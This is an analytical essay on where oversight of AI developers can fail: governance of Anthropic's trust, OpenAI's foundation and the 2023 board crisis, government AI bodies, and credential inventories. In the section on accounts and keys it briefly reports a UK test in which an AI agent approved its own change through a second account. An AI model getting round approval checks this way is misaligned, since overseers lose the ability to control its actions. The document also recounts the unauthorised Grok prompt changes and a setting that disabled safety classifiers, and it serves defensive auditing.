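Profits, patents and code are easy to count, but an overseer's most valuable act may be refusing a dangerous release, and nobody can observe the accident it prevented. Findings about producers may therefore reveal little about overseers. The same studies contain evidence for this objection. Bennedsen and colleagues found no robust effect on profitability when individual board members died. Ewens and Sosyura found no significant change in how often startups replaced their chief executive after losing a director, and concluded that other people could take over the monitoring. These results could mean that overseers are easy to replace or that the measures miss what they do.

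Losing an overseer can also affect a company's share price. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, found that share prices fell by 0.85 percent on average after an independent director died suddenly. The result is based on 108 deaths, and the average loss was about $35 million, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). Investors evidently valued these directors. But share prices measure value to shareholders, and if a safety officer had been blocking a profitable but dangerous product, the price might rise when the officer left.

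Refusals also leave records, so an auditor can count how many releases a committee blocked, delayed or changed, and how often executives overruled it. Suppose it blocked five of 20 proposals under its old chair and one of 20 under the new one. The committee may have become lax, or the company may have started submitting safer proposals. To find out, the auditor could give the current members the old proposals with the outcomes removed, along with invented ones that contain known faults, and see which they reject. This would test their judgement but not their independence, because they wouldn't risk their jobs by rejecting test proposals, as they might by rejecting real ones.

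## Finding the people on whom oversight inside AI companies depends

An overseer's willingness to refuse a release depends partly on who can dismiss them. A defender therefore needs to know who holds each power inside a company and who can take it away. The most important powers are those to train a model, deploy it, delay either step, weaken a safeguard, and dismiss an overseer.

The defender works through the same steps for each decision:

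1. Identify who decides, and who can veto the decision.
2. Find out who appoints and removes each of those people.
3. Record the quorum (the number of members who must take part for a vote to count) and the number of votes needed to pass.
4. Record what happens if a seat is empty or a vote is tied.
5. List the minimal path sets and minimal cut sets.
6. Repeat the exercise for the people who do the appointing.

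The voting rule needs careful reading because "a majority" may mean a majority of all seats or only of the filled ones. If a five-seat committee has two vacancies, a majority of all seats requires all three remaining members to agree, so any one of them can block a decision. If only filled seats count, two members can decide, which makes the committee easier to take over.

The finished map should list posts rather than named people, since it is the post that needs a deputy. The company should also limit who can read the map.

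### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect four of the seven directors through one special share. The founders elect the other three through their own special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote.

Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI reports that the prospectus, the document describing the company to investors, gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees act through the board, by electing directors who would order a pause that the trustees can't order themselves.

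Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) describes the election rules in the final prospectus. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, also describes a check on one of the trust's choices.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Elect three of the trust's four directors | The trustees | No other body has a direct veto |
| Elect the fourth, "designated" director | The trustees | The board's nominating committee, and then employees by a vote |
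| Elect the other three directors | A majority of the founders | Public shareholders, but only if the founders deadlock |
| Appoint a trustee | A majority of the trustees | The nominating committee receives advance notice |
| Change or end the trust | A large majority of stockholders | Depends on which shares count |

Press reports give different numbers of trustees, partly because the number has changed. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of two open seats in October 2026. That raised the number of trustees from three to four, and one seat was still empty when Anthropic filed the final prospectus in November.

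If trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they choose each other, a decision needs three of the four trustees, whether the rule counts all five seats or only the filled ones. Any three trustees form a path set, and any two can block a decision. If all five seats were filled, blocking would take three. The vacancy therefore makes decisions easier to block but doesn't make the trust easier to control. When there were only three trustees, two might have been enough to control it, if the rule counts only filled seats.

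Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. If renewals also need a majority, three trustees could refuse to renew the fourth's term. A trustee who often dissents would then be less secure than the trust's independence from the company might suggest.

### A board majority of one

The trust's majority on the board is also only one seat. Suppose the four directors it elects want to delay a release, and the three elected by the founders oppose them. If the board decides by simple majority, the delay passes only if all four vote for it. Each of them is then a single point of failure, because one resignation or change of mind would defeat the delay.

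A gap of this kind opened in May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still empty in early October, and 凤凰网 listed a vacancy in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided a vote split along those lines even though the trust was entitled to a majority. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. An auditor should check whether the charter adopted for the stock market listing kept the tie-break.

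The trustees also have less freedom over the designated director than over the other three. If they choose someone the nominating committee dislikes, or remove the designated director without alleging misconduct, the committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Mowshowitz may mean this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may know better than the trustees how seriously the company takes safety, but they depend on the company for their pay, and many own its shares.

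The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. A warning gives trustees time to ask their directors to intervene, but it helps little if those directors can't win a vote.

Who decides whether to release a model is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to make such decisions. In 2025, Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, assigned them to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, and if it can act only with both, the absence of either would stop it.

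The public documents explain in detail how directors are elected but contain much less about who can train a model, release it or weaken its safeguards. An outsider can therefore identify the people at the upper levels but not those who make most of the daily decisions.

### How Anthropic's arrangement could change or end

A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the founders' share, so if only three remained, two could direct 50.1 percent of the vote. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders, so a deadlock doesn't stop an election. The share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

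After the share disappears, public shareholders would elect the three directors the founders now choose, and the trust would keep its four seats. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make it harder for a buyer to replace many directors at once. Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure in some detail, though nobody has yet had to use the plan.

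Stockholders can override the trust with a supermajority, a share of the vote that is well above half and rises over time. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, describes this override as a safeguard against bad decisions by trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without knowing the threshold. In October 2026, loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time, because the charter allowed no change without the trust's consent.

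Press reports have put the threshold for changing the trust at 85 percent, but that figure is unconfirmed, and its effect would depend on which shares count. Amazon and Google held 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic's stock after the listing, all of it in shares that carry no general vote. If the rule counts all stock, the two could together block any change. If it counts general votes, the founders, who hold 50.1 percent of them, could block a change alone. They could also end the trust with the support of about 70 percent of the other votes (34.9 of 49.9 points).

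### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit then controlled the company, and its board had six members, including Altman. Four of them voted to remove him. They had the legal power to do so, but four days later OpenAI had agreed in principle to his return.

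Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The threat was believable because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had publicly offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. Other investors also pressed for his return, and many employees stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares fell through. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, but the revolt continued. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

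A map based only on the bylaws would show four directors as a sufficient path set. In practice, the board also needed staff who would keep working and a successor they would accept. It had neither, and the lack of either could defeat the decision. The defender therefore also needs to identify whose cooperation each decision requires after the vote and what those people could do instead. A rival employer with money and computing power belongs on the map even though it has no vote.

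Whether the reversal was a failure of safety oversight is less certain. Fortune describes safety concerns as part of the reported reason for the dismissal, but a later independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted it. If the directors misjudged Altman, the revolt may have corrected a mistake. But the board explained so little that most employees could not tell whether the dismissal was justified, and the same pressure could have reversed a well-founded one. A board that may have to remove a chief executive should prepare an acting successor and decide in advance how much of its evidence it can share with staff.

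### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, now holds 26 percent of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

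Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions. The committee's chair may not serve on the commercial board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the commercial directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. Stokel-Walker reports that the current chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

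For an ordinary release, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough. Decisions can therefore continue when the chief executive is absent, but this arrangement protects less well against takeover if the chief executive can choose the substitute.

A release can be stopped in three ways:

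- The chief executive or the designated substitute refuses it.
- The Safety and Security Committee halts it.
- The foundation replaces the commercial directors, who then overrule or replace the chief executive.

Each route is enough on its own, so a cut set must disable all three. This is stronger than an arrangement in which only the chief executive can refuse, but the routes are not independent. The committee belongs to the foundation, whose board also chooses the commercial directors. An outsider who controlled a majority of the foundation's board could eventually weaken the committee, install different commercial directors and, through them, change the chief executive. The agreements with the two states make this harder to do quietly, but they also make oversight depend on officials willing to enforce them.

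Many foundation directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it hard for them not to be dazzled by potential profits. She considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. She adds that companies have to publish so little that outsiders can't easily tell how well they are governed.

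Replacing the directors is also likely to be the slowest route, and it could meet the same resistance as in 2023. Employees can still leave for a competitor, and the foundation would still need someone to run the company. Staff may be more willing to comply if the committee uses its power to halt one release, because that requires much less of them than accepting their chief executive's dismissal.

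### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Other developers rely more on their own management. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned review of the most serious risks to internal councils. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, gave final review to senior decision-makers. In August 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a framework that assigned particular risks to "risk owners".

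A named risk owner makes it clearer who should act, while a council is better able to keep working when one person is absent. An auditor would still need to know whether a risk owner can stop a release or only recommend stopping it, and how a council votes. Stelling and colleagues found such gaps across the industry.

None of these frameworks created an outside body that could replace the company's directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who might overrule management. This makes him a single point of failure for takeover, however many people review a model, but not for loss, since other managers could keep the reviews going if he were absent.

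### When safety leaders leave

Boards and trusts usually depend on specialists to tell them what is wrong. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company dissolved their team within days and reassigned its remaining members. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024, and the company closed his team too.

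These departures are imperfect examples of an organisation failing to survive the loss of its leaders, because the causes are mixed. OpenAI had promised Sutskever and Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. If he was right, the team was already losing influence, and the resignations were partly a result of that.

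The audit should also distinguish a team from its function. Closing a research team does less damage if another group takes over its experiments, with the same access to models and the same right to report problems. Reassigning the researchers individually keeps their skills in the company but may leave nobody responsible for the work. For each safety team, the map should record who must approve its closure and who would take over its work.

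Of the five trustees named to Anthropic's trust in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah, the current chair, still serves. The trust can therefore replace its members, although seats have sometimes stayed empty. Its expertise has also changed. The other three trustees in November 2026 were the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, it needs dependable technical advice from people whom Anthropic's management cannot dismiss.

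An overseer can also leave to join the company's management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar resigned from the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job influenced his work as a trustee, but a ban on financial stakes doesn't remove the incentive of a possible future salary. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that incentive but would also deter some candidates.

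Companies also recruit overseers from a small group of experts. Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of Anthropic's first trustees until he left in 2024 to work at the US government's AI safety institute. Moves like this can fill one vacancy by creating another. A company that names a successor for its safety chief should check that this person isn't also expected to fill other posts.

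### Concentrated and divided authority

One person can act faster than a committee. If a deployed model starts helping attackers, waiting for a quorum could allow serious harm. A duty officer who knows the decision is theirs also has less reason to assume someone else will deal with it. Giving one person the authority also makes it easier to tell afterwards who made a mistake.

Dividing authority gives the company some protection if that officer is absent, mistaken or under someone else's control. It also forces an executive who wants a release to persuade people with different incentives. But overseers who can't easily be removed may use their independence badly. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that the independent board members at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's could do whatever they wanted, regardless of the damage to Unilever, which then owned the company. Seven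 US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money because of a dispute over the brand's politics.

Giving one person authority to act alone is easiest to justify when delay is dangerous and a mistake is easy to undo. Temporarily stopping a release usually meets both conditions, although it can harm customers who rely on the model. Publishing a model's weights fails the second condition because it is irreversible. A company could therefore let one safety officer order a short pause, but require several people to approve any release or any weakening of a safeguard. The officer would have to justify the pause to those people soon afterwards.

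More than one person should also have to approve an overseer's dismissal, because it can change every later decision. If the chief executive can fire the safety officer without anyone else's consent, the officer may lose the power to pause a release at the first serious disagreement. Requiring the consent of independent directors would help, provided the chief executive cannot replace them. The company would still need a quick way to suspend an officer who had misused the role, and a deputy to take over the power to pause until the directors decide.

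## Finding the officials on whom government oversight of AI depends

Government bodies check AI companies from outside, but their officials also answer to someone. A defender needs to know which law gives a body its authority, who can replace its head, how many technical staff it has, and what it can demand from a company that refuses to cooperate.

### The American, British and European bodies

The US government's AI safety institute, which tests advanced models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

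| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own as of June 2026 | No statute of its own | A 2024 European Commission decision and the AI Act |
| Who chooses the head | The administration | The ministry, under civil service rules | The European Commission |
| Size | $10 million a year | About eight times the US budget, with over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Over 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 |
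| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Companies must comply |

The budget figures come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to close, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Without a statute, the administration does not need to ask Congress before renaming or redirecting the centre.

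The centre also can't require developers to show it their models. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't check whether a company has kept to it.

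The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more money and staff than the US centre, but no more legal power over companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would require legislation.

Only the European body has statutory powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Act gives them to the Commission, which delegates the work to the AI Office. If the Commission dissolved the office, the powers would remain, though the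 people able to use them might leave. The office is not independent of the Commission, whose political leaders could tell it to be lenient with a company.

### Changes of leadership in 2025 and 2026

The US centre had three heads in about four months. The first, Collin Burns, left in less than a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). The Associated Press says the administration fired him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

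Naming an acting head within a day of the announcement shows some ability to replace a leader. But Raman, the acting head, also ran an institute, and if he left, both posts would be vacant at once.

The reporting line changed too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 20 November the administration had replaced Cairncross with the Pentagon's chief information officer. Informal arrangements made with an official may not bind that official's successor.

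Supporters and critics disagree about whether the move weakens oversight. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

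The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It may have stopped because it lost its directors, or because the officials who replaced them ordered it to. In either case, the public has lost most of what the centre can offer, because it has no enforcement powers.

AISI's leadership has changed less abruptly. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so there were two posts to fill when she left full-time work in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. She remains available as vice-chair, which should help her successors, but the government had not named a new adviser when it announced the change. AISI had two directors in November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed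 a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). If they can exercise the same powers, either could cover for the other.

Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, took charge of an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung advises the taskforce. The government had narrowed AISI's mandate in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

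### Disabling an agency without abolishing it

An agency can lose the ability to do its job while keeping its name, office and website. The UK's AISI came close to this in September 2026, without losing any staff or money, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

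AISI regained access to the AI models after 17 days, when the US administration reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A developer can release a model in that time, so even a short interruption could cause AISI to miss a test. Its agreements with several companies did not protect it, because one foreign government could influence all of those companies.

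A company can also decline to submit a model for its own reasons. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI for the second time in a month. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the British government announced plans in October to change legislation and how it responds to AI incidents. An auditor should check whether any new law lets AISI demand access.

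Older agencies show what happens when a government removes its overseers. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025, a federal judge found that the dismissals were illegal but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. A notice rule can give Congress time to object, but it doesn't keep an official in the job.

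A multi-member board offers little protection if it is already short of members. The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. Two seats were vacant in January 2025, so when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, the board lost its quorum. Apart from brief periods when courts reinstated her, it could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members in December.

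A larger board can fail just as quickly if one person can dismiss everyone on it. In 2026 the Trump administration fired all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to a fired member quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. The foundation, which funds scientific research, continued to exist.

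An agency's funding can also depend on one official. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement meant to protect it from annual budget fights, but in February 2025 its acting director declined the next payment and told staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent.

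### Trump v. Slaughter

Until 2026, Congress could try to protect a regulator by forbidding the president to dismiss its members without good cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had that protection. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025, President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

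In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter, holding that the protection of FTC commissioners from removal was unconstitutional. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had supported such protections. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials exercising it so that voters can hold the president responsible for what those officials do.

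This means Congress probably can't create a powerful federal AI regulator whose leaders are safe from dismissal. The majority treated writing binding rules, investigating businesses and suing them as clearly executive work, and an effective AI regulator would probably do all three. Adding commissioners or lengthening their terms would not help, since the FTC already had several commissioners with long terms.

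Congress can still slow a takeover. The Senate can refuse to confirm a permanent replacement, though an acting official may run the agency in the meantime. Congress could also require the agency to send its test results to legislators at fixed intervals. A new head could still produce worse reports, but would have to break the law to hide them.

The Court did not decide how far the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve or to offices without executive power. In a separate 5–4 decision, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her post during her lawsuit, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. An AI body that only tested models and published results would have a better argument for protection from removal than one that could punish companies, but it would depend on someone else to act on its findings.

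Technical staff may also have less job security. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. If staff lost those protections as well, an administration could replace the testers along with the head.

The majority also argued that independent agencies are never truly independent, because officials who don't answer to the president often become more subservient to Congress. There is a real risk that Congress could take over an agency this way. But under the Court's rule, whoever controls the presidency can redirect every federal regulator of this kind, so these agencies are poor backups for one another when the danger comes from the White House.

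### State and European laws as a backup

The ruling concerns the US president's power over federal officials, so it does not let a president dismiss California's elected attorney general or a member of the European Commission. Information reported under state and foreign laws therefore goes to officials whom the federal government can't simply replace.

| Law | What it adds | Can Congress override it? |
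|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | Yes |
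| EU AI Act | Documents and incident reports for the AI Office, which can also test models | No |

Federal pre-emption is a common-cause failure for the three state laws, because valid federal law displaces state law and one act of Congress could therefore remove all three. An executive order can't do this on its own, so Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been reluctant to pre-empt these laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

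How much state oversight would survive a federal law depends on the law's wording. A law that displaced only state rules on safety frameworks might leave California's whistleblower protections and Illinois's audits in place, but a law that displaced all state regulation of AI developers would probably remove both. The OpenAI Foundation's agreements with California and Delaware rest partly on the states' ordinary powers over charities and companies, so they might survive a law aimed at state AI laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with one federal regulator, the president could dismiss its head at will, and a system that now has several recipients would have a single point of failure.

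Congress cannot change the EU's law, but the US government could still put pressure on the EU by threatening tariffs, or ask companies to withhold models from European testers, as it asked them to do with British testers. A company that sells a model in Europe would have a stronger reason to refuse such a request, because it would have a legal duty to comply with the AI Office. But it could avoid that duty by keeping the model out of Europe.

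### Separate recipients with the same source

California and New York duplicate each other less than the table suggests. Their offices can read reports independently, and one may act when the other doesn't. But both usually learn of an incident from the developer, so neither receives a report if the developer overlooks or conceals it.

Suppose that developers fail to report 20 percent of serious incidents, and that each office independently overlooks 30 percent of the incidents reported to it. With one office, the chance that an incident goes unnoticed is

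0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44,

or 44 percent. With three offices it is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.22.

Adding more offices could never bring the chance below 20 percent. If an outside auditor found half of the unreported incidents and passed them to the same three offices, the chance would fall to about 12 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³). The numbers are invented, but they show why an independent source of information can be more useful than another recipient.

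As written, Illinois's audits and the EU's power to test models are therefore the most valuable additions. California's whistleblower protections also help, since an employee can report what managers leave out. Illinois's audits have not begun, and their independence will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can inspect and who receives the full findings. If every company hires the same two firms, whatever those firms overlook will affect the whole industry.

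### Too many overseers

Having many overseers can also make it unclear who is responsible, as dividing authority inside a company can. Small agencies may spend their time reading the same documents instead of examining models. A developer may take its business to the overseer that asks the fewest questions.

A developer can choose the weakest overseer only where one body's approval counts for all of them. If California and New York both require a report, filing in one state doesn't excuse the developer from filing in the other, and the stricter deadline applies in practice. SB 53 allows something close to a single approval, because California can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of some of its own reporting duties. That saves paperwork, but a weakened federal standard could then weaken California's oversight unless the state withdrew its acceptance.

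Developers have much more freedom when testing is voluntary. A company can give a model to the US centre but not to AISI, or to neither. It can truthfully say that a government body has tested its models even if neither body tested the latest one. That claim is useful only if the company also publishes who tested which version, for how long and with what access.

Confusion about responsibility is easier to fix, and agencies can do it without giving up the backup. They can agree that one of them leads the response to each kind of incident, that all of them receive the report, and that another takes over if the lead has not replied within a set time. The second agency needs its own legal authority to act, because otherwise it can only remind the lead to respond.

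## Finding the accounts and keys on which oversight depends

A board or regulator can order a company to restrict a model, but somebody with an account on the company's computers has to carry out the order, and other account holders may be able to undo it. Suppose five executives must sign before anyone can copy a model's weights, and a program counts the signatures. If one administrator can change the number the program requires, that administrator can authorise a copy alone, so the computer system contains a path set of one person even though the written rules show a minimal path set of five.

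A defender therefore needs an inventory of credentials as well as a map of offices. The inventory should record what each credential allows and which posts hold it, but never the passwords or keys themselves.

### Six powers and four questions

The inventory should cover six powers. Each can fail through takeover or through loss.

| Power | Risk if the wrong person has it | Risk if nobody can use it |
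|---|---|---|
| Alter a model's standing instructions | The model behaves differently for every user at once | A faulty instruction stays in place |
| Switch off logging or monitoring | Later misuse leaves no trace | A broken monitor keeps blocking urgent work |
| Copy model weights | Someone else can run the model without safeguards | The company can't move or back up the model |
| Approve a release | An unsafe model reaches the public | A safer replacement can't go out |
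| Grant access to others | The holder can usually acquire the other five powers | Nobody can take over from staff who leave |
| Restore from backup | An old version with weaker safeguards returns | The company can't recover from an accident or sabotage |

For each power, the defender asks four questions:

1. How many people hold the credential?
2. Does its use leave a record that they cannot edit?
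3. Can the company revoke it quickly?
4. Can the work go on if it is lost?

The number of holders should include everyone who can obtain the credential, such as staff who can reset its password. It should be a number of people, not accounts, because one person can control several accounts. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an AI agent approved its own change through a second account.

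Quick revocation helps only once somebody has noticed a problem. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks. An audit that timed only the revocation would have missed that delay. The contractors did not take model weights or reach customer data.

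The best way to answer the last question is to have a deputy do the job without any help from the usual holder.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer supplies with every conversation. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly ignored sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, blamed an employee's change to the prompt, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. Users noticed, and xAI reversed the change.

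Early on 14 May, three months after the text was restored, somebody made another unauthorised change to the prompt, and Grok began making claims about violence against white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's code review and that the company did not disclose who had made it. Users again spotted the problem, which lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

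IT-Online lists three remedies that xAI announced:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Publishing the prompts creates a record that xAI can't quietly rewrite, because anyone can save a copy. But outsiders would still need a way to confirm that Grok is using the published text. The extra checks address the cause more directly. Since xAI already had a review process, an auditor should ask who can still bypass it and whether it binds executives too. The monitoring team could detect changes sooner, but both prompt changes were conspicuous, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

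### One setting that disabled two safeguards

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

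This was a common-cause failure, because the same setting disabled both the blocking and the logging that should have revealed that the blocking had stopped. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. One of its models marked 1,197 of them as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

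The investigation was possible only because the transcripts had survived separately from the safety logs. Anthropic concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. The inventory therefore needs to list the settings that can disable a safeguard as well as the people who can change them.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

A signing key can be more powerful than any one person's account because its holder can create the digital tokens that prove who a user is. At an AI company, a thief with such a key might be able to impersonate all five executives whose signatures the rules require.

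The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined a theft of this kind. A hacking group linked to China entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key still worked. The key was for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

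The US State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alert to search the log. The alert had given false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Customers without the premium service could not see that log.

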